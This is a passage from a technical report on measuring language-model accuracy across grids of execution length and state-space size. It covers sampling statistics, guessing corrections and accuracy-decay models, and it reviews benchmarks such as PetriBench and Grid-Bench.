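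These tokens are usually better used on new problems than on repeated answers to old ones. Miller separates the uncertainty into variation between questions and variation between a model's answers to the same question. Repeating a question reduces only the second. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, 25 questions answered four times each give a result with twice the variance of 100 questions answered once, although both require 100 answers. Repetition makes sense when good questions are scarce, but a generator can make as many as the tester wants.

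Two models should be compared on the same problems. Some problems in a cell are harder than others, and sharing them removes much of that variation from the difference between the models' scores. In another of Miller's examples, where the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no variation between repeated answers, using the same problems reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

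### Correcting for guessing

A model that guesses among 2 states will be right half the time, but with 40 states it will be right only 2.5% of the time. These are the chance baselines of the two cells. Suppose a model really solves a share s of the problems and guesses on the rest, with chance c of being right. Its measured accuracy is

p = s + (1 − s)c

and solving for s gives the usual correction:

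s = (p − c)/(1 − c)

If a model can solve 40% of problems at every size and guesses on the rest, its raw accuracy will be 70% with 2 states and 41.5% with 40. A heat map of raw accuracy would show a steep decline along the state axis, even though the model's ability hadn't changed. Two cells can also have the same colour when the model's ability differs: a raw 60% becomes 20% after correction with 2 states and 59% with 40. The tester therefore needs to correct cells with different baselines before putting them on the same colour scale.

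If every cell has the same baseline, the correction stretches the scale but doesn't change the shape of the surface. *The NCRI domains* describes a sweep over chains of conditional arithmetic in which every answer lies between 1 and 20. The best fixed guess is right at least 5% of the time at any chain length. Answer format also affects the baseline, and Ravkine reports gaps of 30 percentage points between multiple-choice and write-in versions of the same task.

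The correction for guessing widens the confidence interval by a factor of 1/(1 − c). In a 2-state cell, an uncertainty of 13 points becomes 27. Measuring a corrected accuracy of 50% to within 5 points takes about 1,150 problems in that cell, three times as many as would be needed if guessing never worked.

The scoring rule can also change the guessing baseline. Samiei and colleagues describe "task accuracy" as whether the model reports the true state, but they also write that an answer counts only if every earlier turn was right. On a 2-state machine with 40 actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 50% after 50 steps. Guessing would do as well if only the current state matters, but it would almost never succeed if all 50 turns must be right, in which case 50% is a strong result.

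The correction also assumes that a model guesses evenly when it doesn't know, which is often false. On unsatisfiable formulas, Sourav and Balwani found that Llama3-70B was right only 15.9% of the time, because it usually claimed the formula had a solution. Correcting this for a 50% baseline gives −68%, which can't be a share of problems solved but does show a strong bias towards one answer. Reporting accuracy separately for each correct answer makes such a bias visible.

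The formula needs a small change when some responses are cut off before giving an answer, because those responses can't be correct guesses. If a share t of responses is cut off, correct guesses can come only from the remaining unsolved problems, so s = (p − c(1 − t))/(1 − c). For a 2-state cell with 40% correct and half the responses cut off, the ordinary correction gives −20% and the adjusted formula gives 30%.

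### When 50 answers are worth nine

All the intervals above assume independent problems, and questions about the same run are not independent. Suppose one machine runs for 100 steps and the model is asked for its state after every 10. If the model makes a mistake at step 12 and carries on from the wrong state, it will probably get the remaining nine questions wrong. Samiei and colleagues also found that smaller models became less accurate over a long run even when scored on whether each new step followed from their own previous state. They attribute this to earlier mistakes left in the conversation.

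Suppose a cell contains 50 problems, ten from each of five machines, and the results from the same machine have a correlation of 0.5. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent problems:

50 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 9

At 50% accuracy, the uncertainty is then about 27 points either way, twice the figure calculated from the number of problems alone. Miller found a similar effect in real evaluations. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large. For RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

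Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how often answers from the same group are right or wrong together. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are still too narrow for small samples, and that only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group worked well. In a grid, the simplest solution is to generate a new machine for every problem.

Reusing a machine across cells causes a different problem. Lima and colleagues stopped each run at the model's first wrong step, so a machine whose run ended at step 12 also counted as a failure at steps 20, 40 and 60. If a tester used the same runs to fill one cell for each of these lengths, the machines within each cell could still be independent. But an unusually easy set of machines would raise accuracy in all the cells together, and the surface would look smoother than the evidence justifies.

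### Sampling more where the model is unsure

Putting the same number of problems in every cell can be wasteful, since a model may almost always succeed in some cells and almost never in others. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that the most informative problems are those a model passes about half the time. Under the Rasch model, the information one answer gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, about a fivefold difference. Sourav and Balwani used a looser rule, choosing levels at which each model scored between 30% and 90%.

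For a 6×6 grid, a tester might start with 20 problems in each cell, or 720 in all. If ten cells have intermediate accuracy, raising each of them to 380 problems takes another 3,600. The total of 4,320 is less than a third of the 13,680 needed to put 380 problems in every cell. The tester must then choose how to weight the cells in any overall average, because pooling all the answers would give most of the weight to those ten cells.

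The tester can also use a statistical model to choose each new problem. In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) developed methods for doing this in human perception experiments, which look for the faintest stimulus a person can detect. After each yes-or-no response, their program updates an estimated surface of detection probability, then picks the next test by how much its result should clarify where the surface crosses the threshold. The same approach can search for an accuracy contour if responses are recorded as correct or incorrect instead of detected or not. They note that methods that reduce uncertainty everywhere can waste tests far from the threshold. Methods that score a test only by its effect at the tested point tend to choose points at the edge of the range, while those that score it by its effect on the whole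 surface choose points inside the range, near the threshold.

Concentrating samples near an estimated boundary too early is risky. In one two-dimensional test in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026), a method that sampled closest to the current estimate of the boundary missed entire regions of it and, by one measure of distance, did worse than random sampling. A first pass over the corners alone can also miss what lies between them. In satisfiability problems, corners at 2 and 8 clauses per variable would miss the peak in solver effort near 4.3. A coarse pass should therefore include interior cells.

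Sampling near 50% accuracy is also the wrong plan for finding where a model is reliable enough to use. A model that answers 50 out of 50 problems correctly could still have a true accuracy of 93%. Showing that accuracy is above about 99% takes 380 problems without an error, all in cells where a search for the 50% contour would place few problems.

### Combining neighbouring cells

Results from neighbouring cells can make each estimate more precise if accuracy changes smoothly. A simple approach is to fit a logistic surface to all the answers:

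ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂y + β₃xy

The two structural dimensions are x and y, and β₃ lets the effect of one depend on the value of the other. With 20 problems per cell, a 6×6 grid gives 720 answers for estimating four coefficients. If guessing is possible, the formula should describe s, the share solved, instead of p, so that predicted accuracy levels off at the chance baseline rather than zero.

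The formula can dictate the result, because this surface can't represent accuracy that falls and then recovers along one axis, and it turns a sudden drop between two cells into a slope. Partial pooling is a compromise that lets a cell depart from the fitted surface if it has enough data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for such models and recommends it even when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points.

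Suppose the surface predicts 80% for a cell in which the model got 10 of 20 problems right, and the fit gives that prediction as much weight as 20 problems. The combined estimate is (10 + 16)/40, or 65%. If the model had got 190 of 380 right, the estimate would be 51.5%, because the cell's own results would count for much more than the prediction.

NIST found that models of this general kind often gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. A tester can check those assumptions by fitting the surface without some of the cells, then comparing its predictions with the actual results in those cells. Publishing the raw counts beside the smoothed map lets readers see whether the smoothing produced a feature that isn't in the data.

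## What shapes do accuracy surfaces take, and what do they mean?

The simplest model of an accuracy surface treats a problem as a chain of steps that must all be right. Let p be the per-step accuracy, which is the probability of performing one step correctly, given that all earlier steps were correct. If p is the same at every step, the accuracy a after N steps is

a = p × p × ... × p = p^N

The 50% horizon is the number of steps at which accuracy falls to one half. Setting p^N to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

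N = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

When p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, 1 − p, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% extends the horizon from about 69 steps to about 693.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step adds less than one point on a one-step test, but it multiplies the length of task a model can handle by ten. To measure this length, they gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then a list of words whose numbers the model had to add up. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could sum 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If p were constant, GPT-5 would be right on 99.990% of steps and Claude on 99.948%. A one-step test would need tens of thousands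 of problems to detect that difference.

### Adding a second axis

Now let p depend on the state-space size s, the number of possible states, so that accuracy is p(s)^N. Suppose p is 0.99 with 10 states, 0.97 with 30 and 0.90 with 100. These invented values give the following grid of accuracies, in percent. The bars mark where accuracy crosses 50%.

```
               Steps
               5       10      20      40      80
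 10 states     95      90      82      67   |  45
 30 states     86      74      54   |  30       9
100 states     59   |  35      12       1       0
```

The crossings are at about 69, 23 and 7 steps. The line through them is the 50% accuracy contour, and the model usually succeeds in the cells to its left. For any other accuracy level a, the contour is at N = ln(a)/ln(p(s)).

If accuracy is p^N, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon in every row, whatever the value of p, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. Ord (2025) makes the same prediction for agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, but measures task length by the time a person would need instead of the number of steps. One row of a grid is therefore enough to test the model. If the 80% horizon is well over a third of the 50% horizon, accuracy stays high for longer than p^N predicts and then falls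 faster.

### Additive effects and interactions

The logistic surface used to smooth grids works in log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)). Two axes have additive effects on this scale if a given move along one axis lowers the log-odds by the same amount at every position on the other. In an invented example, a longer chain lowers the log-odds by 2, and so does a larger number of states.

| | Few states | Many states |
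|---|---|---|
| Short chain | 98% | 87% |
| Long chain | 87% | 47% |

Adding states lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points on short chains and by 40 on long ones. The effects of state count and chain length are exactly additive in log-odds, so the larger drop doesn't mean that the two difficulties make each other worse. The drop is smaller on short chains because accuracy there starts near 100%, where a large change in log-odds changes accuracy only a little.

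*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) reports a 4×4 grid of a small model's accuracy on sums, with the number of terms on one axis and the number of digits on the other. Accuracy dropped by 11, 13, 18 and 20 points across the four rows, but the drops in log-odds were more even, at about 1.07, 1.12, 1.06 and 0.91.

Two axes interact when their effects are not additive, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) separates real interactions from those that arise only from the shape of the log-odds curve. It estimated the interaction between context length and reasoning depth at −0.028 in log-odds, with an interval that included zero.

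The choice of scale can decide whether there is an interaction at all. In the p(s)^N grid above, going from 5 to 20 steps subtracts 1.46 from the log-odds with 10 states and 2.34 with 100, so a logistic fit would find an interaction. But taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln a) = ln N + ln(−ln p(s))

which is a sum of one term for depth and one for size, with no interaction. The choice of scale can even reverse the direction of an effect. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, measured how doubling a task's length affected accuracy on its first 24 steps. Accuracy fell by 9.5 points when each step used the previous result and by 3.6 points when the steps were independent. In log-odds, the independent version had the larger fall, because it had started at 99.9%.

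Evidence of an interaction is stronger when an effect changes direction across the grid. If extra states lower accuracy on short chains but raise it on long ones, no change of scale can remove the interaction.

### Plateaus and cliffs

Many measured curves stay near 100% for longer than p^N allows, then drop more steeply. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant error rate per output token fitted their data poorly. Their alternative assumes that small errors in the model's attention mechanism, which selects relevant parts of the text, build up as the task gets longer. The answer goes wrong only when the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which errors can occur. For a task of length c with q = 2, it simplifies to

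a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this curve with geometric decay when both have a 50% horizon of 20 steps.

| Steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric decay | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Accumulating errors, q = 2 | 100% | 94% | 50% | 16% | 4% |

The 80% horizon is now 66% of the 50% horizon instead of 32%. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with three models, using about 200,000 prompts, and it usually fitted well.

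That doesn't establish the mechanism, because other formulas can produce similar curves. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured 19 curves for tasks such as shifting every letter in a string or adding long numbers. Geometric decay fitted all 19 badly. Four formulas with a plateau and a steeper fall fitted about equally well, and their estimates of the 50% horizon typically agreed to within 6%. A tester can therefore trust the position of such a drop much more than any explanation based on its exact shape.

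A steep drop in final accuracy can also come from a small, smooth decline in per-step accuracy, p. In a row of a grid where every problem has 50 steps, if p is 99.9% for small state spaces, 99% for medium ones and 95% for large ones, final accuracy is 95%, 61% and 8%. From small to large state spaces, per-step accuracy falls by about 5 points and final accuracy by 87. Widely spaced depths also make a gradual decline look like a collapse. If p is 99% at every step, accuracy is 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and almost zero after 1,000.

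Demonstrating a true threshold requires closely spaced cells around the drop. A useful measure of steepness is the distance between the 80% and 20% accuracy points, divided by the 50% horizon. This ratio is exactly 2 for geometric decay and close to 0 for a sudden jump. Hou and colleagues found values between 0.61 and 1.55, so their "accuracy cliff" is steeper than geometric decay but not a sudden jump. The same check would apply to the collapses in *Logical Phase Transitions*.

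Theory can also predict a threshold without a jump, where the accuracy curve has a sharp corner and then declines gradually. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (2025) derives a limit on accuracy for models that answer multi-step questions in one pass. The limit is 100% until the information a problem requires, β, exceeds the model's capacity, C, by one unit. Beyond that threshold, the limit is (C + 1)/β, which is still 50% when β is twice the threshold.

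The tester should also check whether the drop comes from the output budget. *CodeWalk* (2026) tests models on how the running time of a chain of programs grows with the size of the input. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 53.8% with one program to 3.8% with two, but almost all the new failures were timeouts. A larger budget might move or remove this cliff, but it wouldn't remove a limit on what the model can work out. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy declined gradually, from 68.8% with one program to 35.0% with ten.

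A threshold is more convincing if the mathematics of the problem predicts its position. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests whether models can tell which items are equivalent, given a list of equivalent pairs. One model's error rate rose above 80% just after a critical value, log(n)/(n − 1), that depends only on the problem size n. DeepSeek-R1's errors followed a very different pattern, so even if the problems change abruptly at that value, not every model fails there.

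### Cells that break the trend

A surface is non-monotone if accuracy sometimes rises as a problem gets larger or longer. A rise in a single cell may be noise, but rises can also have systematic causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on plain addition varied so erratically with length that Raju and Netrapalli's formula did not fit at all. They suspected that the model used different methods at different lengths. When they told it to use one method, the formula fitted again.

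In *CogniLoad*, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve as the share of distractors rose, so a mixture of relevant and irrelevant material could be harder than either extreme. *CogniLoad* allowed for this by adding a squared term to its log-odds formula, which improved the fit for 18 of 22 models even after a penalty for the extra term.

Sinha and colleagues found another dip in accuracy when they kept the total number of steps fixed and changed how many the model performed per turn of a conversation. Gemma3 12B did best with either many short turns or a few long ones, and failed badly in between. Qwen3 32B did worse with many short turns. Because the total is fixed, each experiment follows a single curve through the grid of turns against steps per turn.

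### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, applied the geometric model to three kinds of task:

- **Alien Grid:** the model tracks a 3×3 grid of numbers through rotations, shifts and swaps.
- **Symbolic Pointers:** the model updates seven variables that must always hold different digits.
- **Social Logic:** the model tracks alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new link can imply others.

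The benchmark tested five models at ten depths, from 5 to 50 steps, with 40 trials in each cell. That makes 2,000 trials for each of the three tasks, or 6,000 in all. Task type has no numerical order, so crossing it with depth gives three sets of depth curves rather than an accuracy surface. The models were old when the benchmark appeared in June 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, dates from February 2025. None of the models was specialised for reasoning.

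The table gives the fitted per-step accuracies. The fitting procedure did not allow values below 0.5, so the two entries of 0.500 mean only that the model almost always failed.

| Model | Alien Grid | Symbolic Pointers | Social Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 | 0.987 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek (chat) | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.634 | 0.500 |
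| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 | 0.767 | 0.500 |

On Symbolic Pointers, Claude's fitted value implies a 50% horizon of 53 steps, and its measured accuracy at 50 steps was 55%. Of the failures on this task, 69.5% were illegal assignments, such as giving two variables the same digit.

Social Logic was far harder, with 1,953 failures in 2,000 trials. Claude scored 35% at 5 steps and 5% at 10, and no other model solved any problem longer than 5 steps. Chapra and colleagues give Claude a 50% horizon of 4.7 steps, which is below the shortest depth they tested. Their fit also overstates Claude's accuracy at 5 steps, predicting 48%, because a few correct answers at depths of 25 to 50 pulled the estimate up. The 5-step result alone would give p = 0.81 and a horizon of 3.3 steps.

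Chapra and colleagues suggest that the early collapse reflects a limit of the models' architecture, since an error in one link can spread to every connected agent. The evidence for this is weak. At 15 steps, telling Claude to restate every relationship after each update left its score at 0 out of 20, but numbering the agents' positions in the prompt raised it to 20%, so at least part of the difficulty depended on the prompt's format.

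Chapra and colleagues also compared each model's written steps with the correct ones and found that 14.5% of correct final answers followed at least one wrong step. For Claude, the share was 8% on Symbolic Pointers and 56% on Social Logic. These answers count as successes when p is fitted, so the fitted values are not pure measures of per-step accuracy.

The geometric model fits some of the curves poorly, such as Claude's on Alien Grid, despite the paper's statement that it fits all three tasks.

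| Steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 58% | 25% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.929^N | 69% | 48% | 23% | 11% | 5% | 3% |

Accuracy fell faster than predicted at first, then levelled off. Across the four greatest depths, Claude got 19 of 160 problems right, while the formula predicts between 7 and 8.

### When per-step accuracy isn't constant

If a problem counts as solved only when every step is right, its probability of success is always p₁ × p₂ × ... × p_N, where pᵢ is the probability of getting step i right given that all earlier steps were right. The geometric model adds the assumption that these probabilities are all equal, both within a problem and across problems.

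Errors that spread don't affect the product p^N, because a run has already failed after its first mistake and p covers only steps that follow a correct state. Chapra and colleagues disagree, arguing that these errors make accuracy fall faster than p^N since one mistake corrupts all later steps. Spreading errors do matter when a model could still recover, or when a tester averages accuracy over all steps, including those after a mistake.

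Sinha and colleagues measured the effect by editing conversation histories so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. For models that answered without reasoning first, accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models were still vulnerable, but Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were not, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Many smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were correct. This second decline does reduce the product, because it lowers per-step accuracy even when the model has made no mistakes.

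The position of the first mistake is a less direct test. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that most models first went wrong in the first 10–40% of a procedure. Constant per-step accuracy can produce the same pattern, so it does not by itself show that models are weaker at the beginning. With p = 0.97 and 50 steps, half of the failed runs would first go wrong by about step 16, a third of the way through.

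Zhao tested the assumption more directly by giving Qwen3-8B the same 24 steps, once as a whole task and once as the first half of a 48-step task. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. Per-step accuracy can depend on the length of the whole task, so a grid designer who changes only N may also change p.

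Splitting a task also tests whether the per-step accuracy p is constant. If it is, doing two halves separately gives p^(N/2) × p^(N/2) = p^N, so splitting doesn't improve accuracy. When Hou and colleagues split a task about multiplying strings of quantum operators, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% horizon rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits the Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves, with a separate model call for each. The error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew, even though each extra disk triples the number of reachable arrangements. A larger state space need not make each step harder if the model is given only the information needed for that step.

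Self-correction can slow the decline in accuracy. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) criticises the argument that a 1% error rate per token would leave only 37% of 100-token answers correct. Models often revise earlier statements, and the paper proposes that most of the risk of error comes from a few key tokens. GPT-5's results on long multiplications illustrate the problem with counting every token. It got 97.8% of them right, using about 8,700 tokens on each. If every token had to be correct, that accuracy would require an error rate of no more than about three per million tokens. The steps in the geometric model should therefore be operations in the problem, not tokens in the response.

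Mixtures of easy and hard problems also make accuracy level off. Suppose half the problems in every cell have p = 0.99 and half have p = 0.80. Accuracy is 64% at 5 steps, 41% at 20 and 33% at 40. A single p that matched the 5-step result would predict 17% at 20 steps and 3% at 40. Accuracy falls more slowly in the mixture because nearly all the correct answers at higher step counts come from the easy problems. This could explain Claude's flat results on Alien Grid, though lucky answers could contribute too. It could also help explain GPT-5.6-Sol's slow decline on CodeWalk, where raising its one-program accuracy to the tenth power would predict 2% instead of the observed 35%.

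Such a curve can wrongly make it look as if a model becomes more reliable as it works through a task. Zhao proves that any sufficiently shallow success curve of a common type can come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates. Running each problem more than once can show whether a cell's average combines problems the model nearly always solves with others it nearly always fails. In the example above, two independent runs of the same 20-step problem would both succeed 33% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, the figure would be 0.41², or 17%. Repeated runs are, however, a poor way to make the average more precise.

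## What have grids of execution length and state-space size found?

In all of the studies below that vary execution length, accuracy falls as the model has to follow a machine for more steps. The effect of the machine's size is harder to isolate because enlarging a machine usually also adds rules to the prompt or work to each step. Some of these studies vary only one dimension, and the true grids jointly vary quantities that are related, but not identical, to execution length and state-space size.

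### Machines that follow a list of rules

The finite-state machines of Samiei and colleagues are the simplest case, since each step requires only one look-up in a list of rules. Accuracy fell as the runs got longer, and it also depended on how many states and actions the machine had. A machine needs a rule for every pairing of a state and an action, so 2 states with 40 actions and 40 states with 2 actions both take 80 rules. Models had more trouble when each state offered many actions than when they had to keep track over a long span. State-space size is therefore an incomplete measure of a machine's size, since a machine with only 2 states can be hard to run if it has 40 actions.

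A Turing machine adds a tape, which the machine reads and rewrites one symbol at a time. To simulate it, a model has to track the state, the position on the tape and everything written there. When Lima and colleagues gave 116 random Turing machines to four models, accuracy declined sharply after about 20 transitions. TMBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, also sweeps execution length by having models run Turing machines for many steps.

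In a test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, so twenty transitions is not a general limit on how many steps a model can follow. The two lengths should not be plotted on the same axis, though, because finding a number and adding it to a total is a different amount of work from updating a tape.

### Petri nets

A Petri net is a model of a system in which events can happen in different orders, such as a factory line or a communication protocol. It consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. A transition can fire if the places that feed it hold enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and adds tokens to the places the transition leads to. The state of the net, called its marking, is the number of tokens in each place.

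Suppose place A holds two tokens and place B holds none. Transition t takes one token from A and adds two to B. The token counts (A, B) go from (2, 0) to (1, 2) to (0, 4), and then the net stops because A is empty. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on six kinds of question about such nets. The table applies each kind to this example.

| Task | Question about the example | Answer |
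|---|---|---|
| MinimumTokenSteps | How many firings does it take to get at least three tokens into B? | 2 |
| ReachableMarkings | How many markings can the net reach within one firing, counting the first? | 2 |
| L0 liveness | Is t dead, meaning that it can never fire? | No |
| L4 liveness | Can t always fire again eventually, whatever has happened so far? | No |
| Deadlock | Can the net get stuck, with no transition able to fire? | Yes |
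| Boundedness | Is there a limit to how many tokens a place can hold? | Yes |

If we add a transition u that takes two tokens from B and returns one to A, the net still has only three reachable markings, but it can no longer get stuck, and t can always fire again. If u returns two tokens instead of one, the net can go from (1, 2) to (3, 0), and repeating the cycle increases the number of tokens without limit. Changing that one number turns three reachable markings into infinitely many without adding places or transitions, so the size of the diagram is a poor guide to the size of the state space.

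### What PetriBench varies

The benchmark has 4,800 questions, divided equally into easy, medium and hard. Each net supplies only one question, so answers within a cell are not related through a shared net. Guessing scores 50% on the four yes-or-no tasks, which have equal numbers of each answer, and almost nothing on the two that require a number.

Koussios and colleagues control difficulty mainly through two parameters. Causal generation depth sets how much of the net determines the answer, and the distractor generation factor sets how much other structure the generator adds in proportion to that part. The distractors share places and transitions with the rest of the net, so a model can't discard them just by finding disconnected parts.

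The two parameters rise together from the easy tier to the hard one, except in ReachableMarkings, which has no distractors. For deadlock questions, the depth goes from 4–5 to 12–13 while the distractor factor goes from 0 to 0.8. The tiers therefore follow the diagonal of a grid and can't show which parameter makes the problems harder. To find out, Koussios and colleagues crossed the two parameters and tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 50 problems in each cell, both at medium reasoning effort.

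GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy mostly fell smoothly as the problems became more complex. Distractors reduced Gemini's accuracy much more than GPT-5.6 Sol's in the deadlock task, but far less in MinimumTokenSteps, where Gemini's accuracy depended mainly on causal depth. With 50 problems per cell, a single odd cell would mean little, but a difference across a whole heat map is better evidence.

Much of this would not appear in an ordinary table, as the tier results for the same two models at the same effort setting show. Each entry gives percentage accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems.

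| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| MinimumTokenSteps | 77.5 / 48.8 / 9.0 | 99.2 / 77.8 / 36.8 |
| ReachableMarkings | 75.0 / 37.8 / 12.8 | 80.8 / 37.5 / 9.0 |
| L0 liveness | 82.5 / 59.0 / 55.0 | 90.5 / 73.0 / 66.5 |
| L4 liveness | 84.0 / 62.5 / 58.0 | 80.0 / 58.5 / 50.0 |
| Deadlock | 99.0 / 68.0 / 51.5 | 92.5 / 52.0 / 48.5 |
| Boundedness | 91.0 / 57.5 / 42.5 | 69.5 / 55.5 / 51.5 |

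Both models' accuracy on deadlock questions falls to about chance. Nothing in the table suggests that they respond differently to distractors.

One weakness of the grid is that deeper problems get more distractors even when the distractor factor stays the same, because the factor is a proportion. In MinimumTokenSteps, a factor of 0.05 adds two distractor-building steps to a net with 40 relevant transitions and eight to a net with 160. Depth can increase without adding distractors only when the factor is zero. Setting the number of distractors directly would have separated the two axes more cleanly.

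Depth also means different things in different tasks. In MinimumTokenSteps, it is the number of firings in the shortest solution, which is an execution length. In most other tasks, it is the number of times the generator expanded the net. Koussios and colleagues found that boundedness became difficult after a few expansions, while MinimumTokenSteps remained manageable at much greater depths. They don't treat this as evidence that boundedness is more sensitive to depth, since the units differ.

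### Long searches and wide ones

ReachableMarkings comes closest to varying state-space size while holding execution length fixed. The model always has to count the markings reachable within three firings, but the average net grows from 23 transitions in the easy tier to 60 in the hard one. If ten transitions can each fire once, in any order, without affecting one another, up to three firings can produce 176 different markings. With 20 such transitions, there are 1,351. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 75.0% to 12.8% at medium effort therefore happened without an increase in the number of firings. The prompts also got longer, so the larger state space may not account for the whole drop.

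MinimumTokenSteps requires much longer runs, with shortest solutions of 20 to 50 firings in the easy tier and 140 to 170 in the hard one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.5% at around 35 firings. If its accuracy per firing were constant, it would score about 50% at 95 firings and 32% at 155. It scored 48.8% at 95, close to the prediction, but only 9.0% at 155, perhaps because the net and the distractors grow as well. The model also has to find the shortest solution as well as carry it out.

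Some models are much better at one of these tasks than the other. On the hard tier at the highest effort setting, Grok 4.6 got 74.0% of the MinimumTokenSteps problems and 27.0% of the ReachableMarkings problems right, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 53.2% and 86.2%. Like the two hypothetical models in the room puzzle, Grok 4.6 is better at long chains and GPT-5.6 Sol is better at large state spaces. Such differences between tasks grew as the problems got harder.

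Models also made different kinds of mistakes on the two tasks. Koussios and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the earliest error in each of 2,960 failed answers, though people did not check every classification. In MinimumTokenSteps, most failures began with a mistake about how the net works, such as a missed connection or a wrong token count. Errors in counting and removing duplicates made up a much larger share in ReachableMarkings. Models also tended to answer too low in MinimumTokenSteps. No valid solution is shorter than the minimum, so any route behind such an answer must have broken a rule.

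Where the models failed depended heavily on reasoning effort. Averaged over the four task categories, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the hard tier rose from 31.3% at medium effort to 77.8% at the highest setting, where guessing would give about 25%. The grid therefore shows the limits of GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, and finding its limits at the highest setting would require larger problems.

### Grid-Bench: predicting a whole world

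In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a grid of numbers and a list of events that change it. The model had to return the complete final grid in one response, without tools. In one example, an object in a two-dimensional grid first moves one cell to the right. The second event places an obstacle two cells above it. The last event moves the object up by at most two cells, but the obstacle stops it after one. A model that overlooks the second event will put the object in the wrong cell.

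There are eight families of operation:

- **PAINT** replaces one value with another inside a region.
- **REFLECT** mirrors a box of cells.
- **STENCIL** replaces each value in a region with a sum over its neighbours.
- **MIX** makes a similar update, but only to cells it can reach through occupied cells.
- **RELABEL** changes the value of a whole connected area.
- **LAYER** grows or erodes an area by one layer.
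- **MOVE** slides objects until something blocks them.
- **COMPRESS** packs values towards one edge and merges equal neighbours, as in the game 2048.

Each history uses one family, mixed with SET events that write a value into a single cell. The main experiment covers every combination of the eight families, histories of 0, 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64 events, and grids of two, three and four dimensions. Each model gets 1,152 problems, or 192 at each length. The table shows how many of the 192 each model got completely right.

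| Model | 0 events | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 192 | 183 | 145 | 87 | 57 | 25 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 192 | 137 | 91 | 61 | 35 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 192 | 148 | 33 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 188 | 150 | 31 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 191 | 96 | 17 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 191 | 69 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The models copied the grid almost perfectly in the zero-event problems, so trouble reading the grid or writing it in the required format can't explain their failures on problems with events. Accuracy after one event is a poor predictor of accuracy after more. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 did slightly better than Claude 5 Sonnet after one event but solved only about a third as many problems after eight.

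Some of the decline reflects missing answers. At 64 events, Claude 5 Sonnet gave no usable grid on 134 of the 192 problems, so its score doesn't show how well it would have tracked those histories if it had finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to give a usable grid only once at that length.

### Length, dimensions and work per event

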